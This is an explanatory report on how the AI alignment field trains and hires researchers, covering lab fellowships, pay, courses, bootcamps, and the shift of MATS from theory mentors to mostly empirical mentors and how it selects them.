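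In an interview around the end of 2025, Kidd heard a similar complaint from Jacob Haimes, a podcaster who also works on a research fellowship. Haimes passed on a friend's worry that the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. He had also met one or two MATS alumni who were technically strong but weaker at forming a hypothesis and testing it rigorously. Kidd replied that an Iterator is more like a PhD physicist, who comes up with new hypotheses within an established theory. The people he considered typical Connectors, including heads of labs, had told him they already had more ideas than they could carry out.

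Kidd once asked Shlegeris how to produce more people like Shlegeris. Shlegeris said to have them read game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. Yet according to Kidd, Shlegeris's own MATS stream mostly trains Iterators.

### Supervisors and references in late 2025

MATS did another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025, this time including some with people from policy and government organizations, and described the result as a synthesis of impressions. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but technical organizations' growth was limited mainly by a lack of senior researchers to supervise juniors, even when there was money to hire. A few large organizations had people free to supervise but limits on headcount.

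Employers responded by becoming extremely selective. They looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute immediately. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, they relied heavily on references. They trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Professors' letters carried little weight because professors routinely call their students brilliant. Employers wanted evaluations from known AI safety researchers who could compare a candidate with others in the field.

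Employers' reliance on references from people they trust probably hurts mathematicians more than engineers. A mathematician may have excellent letters from professors whom no alignment employer knows. Alignment organizations employ so few theorists that hardly anyone can write the kind of reference employers trust for a mathematician. An engineer who has finished a fellowship with a mentor at a frontier lab has a much better chance of getting one.

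However, the shortage of supervisors also affected experimental work, which grew anyway. The shortage can explain why theoretical work didn't grow only if it was worse for theorists or if they need more of a mentor's time.

MATS also found that frontier labs had two separate kinds of safety job. Researchers test new ideas, while production staff build the successful ones into the company's models without making them worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Production work calls for senior software engineers, and nobody outside a lab can really practice it. Labs mostly fill these jobs internally. This is a change from 2021, when the Anthropic recruiter saw the boundary between research and engineering dissolving, though he was describing who did the experiments, not who worked on the product.

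Some employers thought three-month fellowships were too short to show whether someone could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

### Fellowships run by the labs

A lab that needs to see people work before hiring them can run its own fellowship. Anthropic announced a pilot fellowship with 10 to 15 places, with the first group starting in March 2025. The program was mainly for mid-career technical people who wanted to move into AI safety. Fellows would spend six months with an Anthropic mentor, and each was expected to write a paper as first or joint first author.

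The program grew quickly, and by autumn 2026 Anthropic had taken more than 200 fellows. Fellowships now last four months. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. More than 65 percent of fellows had published work from the program, and more than 35 percent of those in past cohorts had gone on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. If most of the 200 had finished by then, that is roughly 70 people, several times the number of theorists at all the organizations on the 2025 list.

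Anthropic ran the fellowship partly to find people to hire. In the job description, it looked for people who were excited to move into full-time "empirical AI safety research" and interested in a full-time role. In a listing for its engineering students, USC Viterbi (2026) gave the January 2027 tracks as AI safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Applicants need strong Python skills but not a PhD or machine-learning experience. Mathematicians can get in, and Anthropic says some have done well, but as fellows they do experiments.

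The funding is also set up for experiments. The University of Chicago lists the stipend as $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, which adds up to nearly as much as the stipend. An agent foundations researcher would need hardly any of the computing money, so theorists should be cheaper to support, but labs don't seem to have been worried about cost.

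OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot in April 2026, to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. It was especially interested in "empirically grounded" work on subjects such as safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows were to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. A paper could presumably contain a proof, but benchmarks and datasets only make sense for experiments. OpenAI required references and said the program was meant to develop new talent, but it didn't promise anyone a job. Fellows were to get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with public models and tools, so neither program prepares people much for production jobs.

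### Pay and openings

Anthropic has advertised nearly the same alignment job for years. It called the job *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* in April 2024, and job boards listed it as *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* in March 2026 and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* in June 2026. The closest comparisons for theorists are ARC, which advertised in early 2022, and Timaeus, which advertised in spring 2026 for its work on singular learning theory.

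| Advertised | Employer | Work | Yearly pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2022 | Alignment Research Center | Theory | $150,000–400,000 |
| April 2024 | Anthropic, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* | Experiments | $280,000–600,000 |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Experiments | $315,000–340,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Experiments | $350,000–500,000 |
| Spring 2026 | Timaeus | Theory, experiments and engineering | $80,000–200,000 |
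| June 2026 | Anthropic | Experiments | $350,000 |

The January figure is base pay, and Anthropic adds equity to it. The top of Timaeus's range includes a 25 percent bonus for working at one of its hubs.

Timaeus used one pay scale for theorists, experimenters and engineers, and ARC's theorists could earn more in 2022 than the bottom of Anthropic's range in 2024. So the large pay gap is between frontier labs and nonprofits rather than between engineering and mathematics. But most of the lab jobs are experimental, so a mathematician who wants a lab salary usually has to learn to run experiments. Engineers also have good alternatives outside safety. The job board that carried Anthropic's June advertisement listed a median salary of $300,000 for research engineers, based on 89 salaries from various employers.

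The difference in openings is probably larger than the difference in pay. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had two research staff and hoped to add one or two, according to its post *ARC is hiring!*. It later opened another round, but an update to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* says that ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and didn't expect to resume until the second half of the year. A pause like this can remove a good part of the openings in a field with only a handful of employers.

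Timaeus, which had about 20 people, was looking for three research scientists and an engineer. It described three kinds of scientist. Only one was a theorist, though another would work on statistical sampling methods, which also require a lot of mathematics. Anthropic had about 400 open roles across the whole company in June 2026, but the number in alignment is unknown. A large lab may also hire many people through a single advertisement.

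### What automation does to demand

The experimenters' advantage may not last. In the late 2025 interviews, some teams at frontier labs told MATS that AI had completely changed how they worked within three years. Teams were starting to have AI agents build whole features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors because they could recognize bad code and correct it. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the AI wrote, and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with good judgment about what to do.

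Most of the technical organizations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. The study's author commented that labs still wanted Iterators, but increasingly those who had excellent research taste or were part Connector. A reader, concerned that people might train for Connector jobs that never appeared, asked how well the 2024 study had held up. MATS hadn't formally checked. Interviewees in 2024 had disagreed about future needs, so this forecast deserves some caution even though more employers now agree.

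The five AI agents that worked in parallel on an alignment failure in 2026 were already doing much of a junior Iterator's job. But Anthropic was still advertising for experimenters in June and recruiting fellows in the autumn, so the expected fall in demand wasn't yet visible in its hiring.

Automation also affects theoretical work. At Timaeus, AI assistants do theoretical calculations as well as write code and run experiments, and the hard part is now directing and checking the work. Timaeus compared this to supervising graduate students and preferred people who had done that. For theorists, it counted experience with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, as an advantage. It also expected to need engineers more as it automated more of its research, because someone has to build and maintain the systems. On this evidence, automation helps experienced people in both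 kinds of work more than it helps theorists as a group.

### Mathematicians after AI's results of 2026

AI's recent successes in mathematics have made mathematicians think about alignment. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal and announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. He considers safety the most important issue of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside a machine-learning lab (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). He wants to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI (Cohen, 2026, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*). He had already stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he couldn't be sure what future mathematics had.

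A Fields medalist could find work almost anywhere, so his move is only weak evidence of demand for other mathematicians. It does show that a frontier lab will hire someone whose main skill is proving theorems to work on safety.

Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, argues more broadly in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026) that people must stay in control of AI in every field, and that this will create more skilled jobs than there are people to do them. He is not writing about alignment research in particular, and employers have yet to show the demand he predicts. In a forum discussion of mathematicians' worries about AI, one participant was less hopeful about what mathematicians could do for alignment. In his experience, getting talented people to work on the problem hadn't worked.

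## What career guides, courses and bootcamps taught newcomers

In November 2018, while MIRI and OpenAI were both hiring engineers for safety work, Google Brain engineer Catherine Olsson published step-by-step instructions for programmers who wanted those jobs. Olsson wrote the guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. It begins with the point that not all questions in AI safety are "best tackled with abstract mathematics research", and that coding experiments can help with some of them. Olsson probably began this way because readers did not yet think of AI safety as a field for programmers.

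### Six weeks or six years

Olsson considered software engineers strong if they could pass an engineering interview at Google. They could apply immediately for some jobs, including MIRI's. For jobs that required machine learning, she suggested an introductory online course, then at least 200 hours of implementing and debugging well-known algorithms. She advised readers to pick a subfield that interested a particular lab, read a few dozen of its main papers and rewrite a few of the algorithms. The work didn't need to be original or even about safety. She also recommended emailing the team they hoped to join, because its manager could tell them what they didn't need to learn.

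Her example was Daniel Ziegler, who had strong software skills in January 2018 but knew only the basics of machine learning. On the advice of Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, he spent about six weeks with a housemate studying deep reinforcement learning (training neural networks by trial and error to earn a reward). They read 20 to 30 papers and spent two to ten days on each of several algorithms, starting with easy tasks such as balancing a pole and moving on to Atari games. They kept fixing bugs in one algorithm until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's own version. OpenAI then hired Ziegler, who also had an offer from MIRI.

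Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, compared those six weeks with the six years a PhD might have taken. The comparison makes the short route look a bit easier than it was, because Ziegler already had years of relevant training. He had studied computer science at MIT and started a PhD in machine learning at Stanford. But universities and software companies give many people similar training, and any of them could try the same route.

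Olsson warned in the same interview that AI safety wasn't one field and that different groups needed very different skills. Proving theorems about decision theory, as MIRI's researchers did, was "categorically a completely different type of work" from deep reinforcement learning. Her guide covered only engineering. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note saying that the need for engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that engineers could enter the field with less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

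### What 80,000 Hours tells mathematicians

80,000 Hours currently advises, in *AI safety technical research*, that people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science will probably be a good fit for theoretical alignment research. But there are fewer theoretical jobs, which makes it harder to give these people concrete advice.

The suggested tests of fit also differ for engineers and theorists. Engineers can try to reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, since Google DeepMind's safety team has said it would probably want to interview anyone who could do that and shared its interests. The test for theorists is whether they could have got into a top-ten PhD program in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had aimed for that as undergraduates. A mathematician who fails this test can't do much about it, whereas an engineer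 can practice and try again.

80,000 Hours suggests that aspiring theorists spend 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and another 10 to 100 hours trying to come up with new ideas about it. It thinks most junior theoretical positions are probably in academia, such as PhD places. It also mentions the option of leading empirical research first and moving into theory later.

### Paying people to retrain

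Some people needed money to study full-time, and Olsson pointed them to a grant program that funded career changes. The Long-Term Future Fund also supported individuals. Its grant list, *August 2019* (2019), records 13 grants totaling $415,697. Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate, received $10,000 to improve his machine-learning skills. Stag Lynn received $23,000 to spend a year on skills including programming, theoretical neuroscience and game theory.

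This funder also supported theorists in the same round, so it wasn't obviously favoring engineers in 2019. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel received $30,000 for about a year and a half of research on self-reference, using type theory and category theory. Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics PhD student at MIT, received $20,000 to work on the theory of complex systems.

Skalse had just co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on trained models that develop goals of their own. Oliver Habryka, who recommended Skalse's grant, thought this kind of conceptual work was probably the most important research in alignment and wanted him to do more of it. But Skalse had asked for money to learn machine learning because he thought it would let him do productive safety research sooner.

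Both theorists expected MIRI's researchers to give feedback on their work. Skalse planned to replicate papers, which is easier to do without an expert because you can compare your results with the published ones.

### Agent foundations in the introductory course

People who hadn't yet chosen a type of research could start with AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England. Newcomers to the group kept dropping out because they couldn't follow the discussion. The usual advice at the time was to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to researchers, who didn't have time to explain the basics to everyone. Richard Ngo compiled a syllabus, mostly from existing articles, and the course moved online during the pandemic.

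The nonprofit BlueDot Impact later took over the course, and one of its founders has described the course as the gateway into alignment for thousands of technical people. MATS expected its average fellow to have completed it, so the syllabus affected which kinds of research many fellows knew about when they applied.

| Course | Place of agent foundations | Required reading on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
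| Early 2022 | Week 6, shared with interpretability | 55 minutes |
| Later in 2022 | Week 7, shared with governance and careers | 25–30 minutes |
| Early 2023 | Week 7, as an alternative to governance | About 100 minutes for groups that chose it |
| March 2024 | None | None |

In the first of these versions, agent foundations made up almost half of one week's reading. Later that year, interpretability got its own week, and agent foundations shrank to an introduction to embedded agency and one short post chosen from three, together less than 5 percent of the required reading. Ngo explained in his notes that agent foundations was less closely connected to existing AI systems than the other approaches, and that people disagreed about its relevance to deep learning.

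Ngo wrote that the course wasn't meant to teach programming or machine learning either, and he sent people who wanted those skills elsewhere. For their final projects, participants could train a neural network or do some of Garrabrant's fixed-point exercises.

In early 2023, agent foundations became optional. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds (2023) describes facilitating a group that chose it, although he would have preferred governance. Those who chose it had more to read than either 2022 version had required.

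Agent foundations then disappeared from the main syllabus. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), for the March 2024 course, has sessions on human feedback, oversight of advanced models, interpretability and technical governance, but none on agent foundations. Adam Jones's *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) dates the previous alignment course to March 2023, so BlueDot dropped the topic between then and March 2024. MIRI announced the departure of its agent foundations team three months after the new course began.

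One forum commenter who was tempted to start a course on conceptual alignment still thought the decision was reasonable. They argued that agent foundations was less pressing if advanced AI might arrive soon. They doubted that most beginners would get much from a single week on it, and expected many to wonder why they had to learn it.

According to Jones, 74 percent of participants in the new course attended the last session before the project phase, compared with an estimated 44 percent in 2023. BlueDot had also changed many other things, so the increase is weak evidence about agent foundations. Participants' most common request for changes to the content was for more technical material, and BlueDot responded by adding optional technical exercises.

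Longterm Wiki's *Not Covered* summarizes a supplementary BlueDot post that briefly introduces agent foundations and two other areas missing from the October 2024 course. But Jones had found that optional readings rarely attracted more than 20 people, so the post probably didn't make up for the missing session.

BlueDot's choices also affect courses that other people run. In autumn 2025, TAISI, a group in Toronto, used a near-copy of BlueDot's alignment syllabus. The eight weeks of readings included none on agent foundations. Landes explains in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that groups can use the materials largely without asking permission.

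By 2026 BlueDot Impact had a course called Technical AI Safety. It lists the course's main topics as human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, oversight and AI control (preventing harm even from models that can't be trusted). Participants can also apply for small grants for their projects. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) includes a post reporting $50,000 in rapid grants and another encouraging participants to "vibe-code" their research projects (have AI write most of the code).

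### Bootcamps for engineers

Bootcamps taught the programming that the reading courses left out. In 2022 Redwood Research ran MLAB, a three-week program in Berkeley whose exercises included building transformers from scratch. Redwood later let people apply for access to the curriculum.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), in London, runs a longer program. It has used a deep-learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, so even an organization known for theory has contributed to training engineers. 80,000 Hours warns that this curriculum is probably very hard without a mentor.

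ARENA's 2026 program was for people who wanted to become research engineers or independent researchers. It ran full-time from May 25 to June 26, about as long as Ziegler's preparation for OpenAI. The first week, on the fundamentals of neural networks, was optional. In recent rounds, the remaining weeks have covered transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations of language models, and have ended with a final project.

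Five weeks is enough only for people who already know how to program. One student's guide to becoming a safety research engineer estimates that a beginner needs 700 to 1,400 hours of study to reach the point of running original experiments, or about 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. The student had spoken to people at most of the organizations doing empirical safety research, and they all said reimplementing a recent paper was good practice and a sign of a strong candidate.

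### Why a short course can teach engineering

Machine-learning exercises often have answers that learners can check for themselves. For example, a learner writing a program to calculate derivatives, which are used to train neural networks, can compare its output with the approximation (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h for some small number h. If f(x) = x², x = 3 and h = 0.01, this gives (9.0601 − 8.9401) / 0.02 = 6, which is the correct derivative. If the program returns 3, the learner can see within seconds that it has a bug.

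The same approach works for much larger exercises. Someone who has written their own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can load the published weights (the numbers the original model learned) into it and check whether its output matches the original's. If it doesn't, they can compare the two models layer by layer to find where they first differ.

This makes it easier to find instructors. They need to explain ideas well and find bugs, but not judge whether a new research idea is promising, so someone who recently learned the material can often teach it. Reading courses can also use former students as facilitators. Reynolds, for example, took AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2021 and facilitated groups in the next two years. A course that can turn its students into teachers can grow much faster than one that depends on senior researchers.

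### The problem of choosing a definition

Theory also has exercises with known answers, such as proving a standard theorem. It is harder to teach students how to find the right formalization, meaning a mathematical definition that captures what they wanted to understand.

Suppose a student wants to study AI systems that seek power, and defines an agent's power as the number of different outcomes it can bring about. By this definition, an agent that can set a lamp to any of a thousand colors has more power than one that can only switch a city's electricity on or off. The student might prove a correct theorem about power defined this way, and checking the proof wouldn't reveal the problem. An experienced theorist might notice it in a minute, but a student working alone could spend months on the wrong definition.

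John Wentworth, a theorist who has trained newcomers, reported finding no substitute for years of technical study. This seems plausible, because people who know many technical fields have seen more definitions succeed and fail. A course can present some of those examples, but students probably need to work with a definition for a while to understand why it was a good choice.

Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, a reading for the 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals course, separates software engineering, machine-learning implementation, research direction and theory. He thought strong software engineers could typically learn implementation, but that research direction and theory both took a long time to learn and required working with experienced researchers, in a PhD program or an industrial lab. Empirical researchers therefore face a similar problem to theorists when they decide what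 to test.

Empirical and theoretical research are both hard to teach. Bootcamps teach people to implement experiments, and universities teach people to prove theorems, but neither can quickly teach people which experiments or theorems are worth the effort. The main difference is that an engineer can learn to direct research in a job working on other people's ideas, a chance most theorists don't get outside a PhD.

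### Short courses in theory

MIRI's summer program, the most obvious possible counterexample, mainly selected people who already knew the mathematics. Ngo's syllabus for a more advanced alignment course included a two-week option on agent foundations. That gave people more time with the literature, but the course ended with a literature review or project proposal, which requires much less than finding a useful new definition. The commenter who considered starting a conceptual course wanted participants who had been reading about alignment for months or years, so the course would also have relied heavily on what people had learned beforehand.

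Ngo suggested an ARC contest as a course project. The contest was on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Newcomers could propose a method and get feedback from other people, who looked for situations where it would fail. They didn't need to run an experiment or spend years working on their own problem to get this feedback. But ARC had already done the difficult work of stating the problem precisely.

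*Risks from Learned Optimization* is probably the best evidence that beginners can do good theoretical work quickly. Habryka noted that its authors, apart from Garrabrant, who supervised, had relatively little background in alignment or in research generally. The newcomers were probably unusually talented, and they learned by working on a real problem with a senior theorist. That kind of mentorship is hard to offer in a course like AGI Safety Fundamentals, which had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators in one round in 2021.

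## How MATS went from training theorists to mostly empirical mentors

MATS began as a way to give people who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals a senior theorist to work with. In December 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) announced that it had been running a trial of ML Alignment Theory Scholars, which aimed to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, was the only mentor.

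The organizers interviewed participants recommended by the course's facilitators. Those they chose were paid to spend ten hours a week for six weeks working through Hubinger's reading list. Each finished by writing up and extending an earlier piece of research, usually a forum post, from Hubinger's selection. He used these write-ups to decide who would go on to two months of original research on problems from his own list. A participant could probably have done very well without writing any code.

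SERI hoped this would grow into a self-sustaining community where mentors trained theorists and helped them find research problems and organizations to join. One early commenter was more interested in running a similar program on existing AI systems than one on theory.

### From one mentor to seventeen

By the second round, in summer 2022, MATS had six mentors. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (SERI MATS, 2022) argued that working one-on-one with a mentor was the best way to learn alignment theory research, and that mentor time was the program's bottleneck. The organizers let each mentor write the application questions for their stream, and preferred fellows to start on the mentor's agenda instead of their own, so the choice of mentors mostly determined what fellows would work on.

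For the following winter, SERI MATS (2022) announced 17 mentors. Applicants could also propose research unconnected to any mentor, but MATS warned that this option would likely be more selective.

The table below sorts each round's mentors by the main method of the research they were publishing around that time. Proofs, formal models and conceptual argument count as theoretical, and experiments on trained models count as empirical. Mentors who relied heavily on both count as mixed. A mentor can change category between rounds, as Hubinger did after he joined Anthropic in 2023.

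| Round | Mentors | Theoretical | Mixed | Empirical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial, late 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summer 2022 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 23 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Summer 2024 (partial list) | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |

Some of these judgments are debatable. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, for example, counts as mixed but could reasonably count as theoretical in 2022. MATS later tried a similar classification of its own mentors, called it somewhat subjective, and found that some people fit neither category. But even if every mixed mentor counted as a theorist, theory's share would fall from 76 percent in winter 2022–23 to 47 percent the next summer, 30 percent the next winter and 18 percent in summer 2024.

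The lists are also imperfect. The 2022 figures come from announcements, which didn't always match who actually mentored. Lee Sharkey, who works on interpretability, mentored in winter 2022–23 but wasn't in the announcement. SERI MATS (2023) named Daniel Kokotajlo for that summer, but Claudia Shi mentored instead, and the table counts Shi. The summer 2024 row covers the technical mentors MATS listed on its website in May 2024 and leaves out two governance mentors. According to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, applicants that summer could choose from 40 mentors, so the row covers only a little over half of them.

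### Theorists lost their majority in one round

MATS had more theorists in its third round than in its second, but lost most of them within about six months.

Six of the nine theorists announced for winter 2022–23 did not return as mentors the following summer: Andrew Critch, Nate Soares, Rebecca Gorman, Richard Ngo, Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy. Hubinger stayed but had started combining argument with experiments. Alex Turner, known for theorems about power-seeking, was by then working on steering models by altering their internal activity. Among the returning mentors, only John Wentworth and Jesse Clifton were still mainly theorists. None of the five new mentors that summer was mainly a theorist.

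Competition for mentor places can't explain much of this. Kidd later said MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022. For summer 2023, it turned down only about two people who had expressed interest. So even if both were theorists, most of the missing theorists either didn't want to mentor that summer or didn't hear from MATS at a time that suited them. Kosoy came back the next winter and Ngo was mentoring again by late 2025, so at least those two hadn't given up on the program for good.

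MATS was short of money in summer 2023 and had to ration places for fellows. Its staff acknowledged that funders' preferences partly shaped its choice of mentors, though they said they largely agreed with those preferences. The program had set out to train theorists two years earlier, but when a reader worried that it was neglecting speculative work, MATS replied that it was now primarily a program for prosaic alignment, meaning alignment of systems built with current machine-learning methods. It supported other agendas, including agent foundations, mainly as a hedge and because they might lead to a new way of thinking about the problem.

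### Theorists' fellows who became mentors in other fields

SERI's hope that fellows would become mentors came true, but mostly for other kinds of research. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* profiles several alumni. Two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland, worked under Hubinger in winter 2022–23. Hobbhahn wrote about interpretability there, then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, and was mentoring at MATS by summer 2024. Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training, helped found Timaeus, and was a mentor within a year. Nina Panickssery, who worked under Hubinger the following summer, wrote a paper on steering the language model Llama 2, then joined Anthropic and has mentored at MATS since.

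Before MATS, Thomas Larsen was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism because he liked mathematics and didn't yet have a view about which parts of alignment mattered. He formed one through the program. He worked under Wentworth and then Soares, continued at MIRI, and left to found an organization that lobbied for AI safety policy.

MATS chose these people to advertise the program, so they aren't a fair sample of its alumni. Kosoy gave a counterexample when asked what mentoring had achieved. She said that someone from an earlier round had been hired to work on her agenda and that fellows had written several valuable forum posts. Still, having a theorist as a mentor evidently wasn't enough to keep people in theory.

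### Too much interpretability

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the program's next review, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes how MATS chose mentors at the time. Potential mentors filled in a form, and MATS's executives judged them on six questions, including how much their research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it might help bring about a paradigm shift. The executives also considered how their choices would affect the field. MATS had about 60 fellows per round in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, so Rocket and colleagues worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally steer the field.

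This had arguably already happened. In a comment on the review, Kidd gave the fellows' research areas for that winter.

| Area | Share of fellows |
| --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 44% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% |
| Oversight and control | 17% |
| Agent foundations | 8% |
| Formal verification | 3% |

About five of the 63 fellows were in agent foundations and about two were in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification). The review names 23 mentors but gives the total as 20 in one place and 23 in another.

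MATS decided that interpretability was taking up too much of the program. It planned to cut interpretability's share and increase the shares of evaluations, oversight and control, all of which are mainly empirical. For the next summer, it aimed for 35 percent interpretability and 27 percent oversight and control. It also planned to add governance mentors and set up a board of outside advisors. The plan would shift the balance among empirical researchers, but it didn't include more theorists.

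A commenter objected that MATS produced its fellows' research interests through its choice of mentors and its selection process, so those interests weren't fixed. The commenter wanted more governance research and pointed out that another fellowship, ERA, had set aside two-thirds of its places for governance and technical governance. The argument applies equally well to theory, because a program that rejects most of its applicants has a lot of freedom to decide what its fellows will study.

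### Dropping "Theory" from the name

In April 2023 MATS was still called ML Alignment Theory Scholars. By the time it reviewed that summer's round, it had become ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The new name put theory alongside alignment, rather than making it the kind of alignment research fellows were supposed to do.

MATS (2025) still used that second name when it opened applications in March 2025. The current name, Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, appears on the Alignment Forum's undated *SERI MATS* page and in the profile of Kidd, who lists himself as chief executive from 2026. MATS therefore dropped "Theory" between spring 2025 and 2026, at least two years after theorists stopped being the majority of its mentors, so the new name can't have caused that change. It may, however, put off some mathematicians who would have applied under the old one. One of MATS's seven tracks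 is now called Theory.

### How MATS chose mentors for winter 2024–25

By 2024 MATS had far more willing mentors than it could use. For its winter 2024–25 round, 87 people applied to be mentors. The average number of fellows each expected to take added up to about 223, but MATS had planned for 80.

MATS first looked for advisors by drawing up a list of about 100 candidates, cutting it to about 30 and inviting them. Twelve were available. They came from safety nonprofits, frontier labs, policy think tanks and grantmakers, and most worked in more than one field. Six worked on control or red-teaming and six on interpretability. MATS grouped cooperative AI, value alignment and agent foundations together, and only three advisors worked in that group, one of them on agent foundations.

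The advisors concentrated on applicants in areas they knew. They rated each applicant from 1 to 10, stated how confident they were, declared conflicts of interest, and suggested a minimum and an ideal number of fellows. Every applicant except one, who had applied late, received reviews from at least three advisors. The median applicant had four reviews.

MATS then averaged the ratings, taking confidence and conflicts into account. As a rule of thumb, it accepted everyone who scored 7 or higher. It also accepted some people who scored between 5 and 7, to make the research more diverse and offset any biases in its sample of advisors. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialist advisors' ratings.

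MATS used the advisors' ratings and suggested numbers to decide how many fellows each mentor would get. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from earlier fellows and from its own research managers. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered, so it gave the spare places to other mentors or to people on a waiting list, again partly based on ratings. It also accepted one very prominent researcher who expressed interest after it had expected to be finished. It ended up with 77 fellows.

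| Track | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

The agency track is the closest to theory, but only partly overlaps with it. MATS defined agency as research on modeling optimal agents, how they interact and how to align them with each other. The track included agent foundations, cooperative AI, value learning and shard theory, and people in the last three often run experiments. Other tracks also included some mathematical work.

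### Where the process could have hurt theorists

Only one advisor came from agent foundations and nearly every applicant had at least three reviews, so most reviewers of an agent foundations applicant must have come from other fields. If the specialist gave such an applicant 9 and two experimenters gave 6 and 5, the average would be 6.7, just below the 7 needed for automatic acceptance. Even with a 10 from the specialist, the applicant would need an average of at least 5.5 from two other reviewers, or 6 from three. An interpretability applicant could have several reviewers who already thought interpretability was worth doing.

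The adjustment for confidence might have fixed this. MATS didn't publish a formula, but suppose it had counted the specialist's rating three times because the experimenters weren't sure of theirs. The average would then be (3 × 9 + 6 + 5) / 5 = 7.6, and the applicant would get in. The applicant could also get in at 6.7 through the diversity rule or the extra attention to specialists. But these protections depended on MATS staff deciding that agent foundations was neglected and worth having, and on the one specialist being enthusiastic. No second specialist could offer a different opinion if the first disliked an applicant's approach.

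The results don't suggest a strong bias against theory. MATS accepted 40 percent of agency applicants, compared with 44 percent of all applicants in the table, and one more acceptance would have put the agency track above the overall rate. Interpretability applicants were accepted at a much lower rate, presumably because MATS had decided to take fewer of them.

Agency mentors also received fewer fellows each, about 1.7 compared with 2.2 in oversight and control and 2.6 in interpretability. The agency track therefore had 13 percent of the fellows, despite having 17 percent of the applicants and 16 percent of the mentors. Advisors may have recommended fewer fellows for these mentors, or the mentors may have wanted fewer, which would fit with theoretical work being hard to divide up.

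If MATS had accepted agency applicants at the same rate as oversight and control applicants, it would have had nine agency mentors instead of six, but theorists would still have been a minority. The applicant pool mattered more than anything the advisors did, since only 15 people applied to mentor in the agency track and 56 applied in the three mainly empirical tracks. However, potential applicants could see which mentors MATS had chosen before, and this may have discouraged some theorists from applying.

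A commenter complained that totals by field gave outsiders little basis for trusting the process and asked for names. MATS had promised the advisors anonymity so that they would be honest, but it later named ten of the 12, with their consent. At least five of the ten had mentored at MATS: Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Lee Sharkey, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda. All five are mainly experimenters. The conflict-of-interest rule excluded advisors' ratings of themselves, but it can't do much about people's tendency to think well of research like their own.

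For summer 2025, MATS kept these ten advisors and added five more. One was Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, whom the Long-Term Future Fund had paid in 2019 to study self-reference. Two others were Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who had mentored theoretical work at MATS. The panel therefore had more people who could judge theorists' applications, while competition was increasing.

### From accepting everyone to accepting 27 percent

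In summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, and MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 57 mentors took part. Shortly before the winter 2026 round began, Kidd put its acceptance rate at 27 percent.

| Round | Share of mentor applicants accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | 100% |
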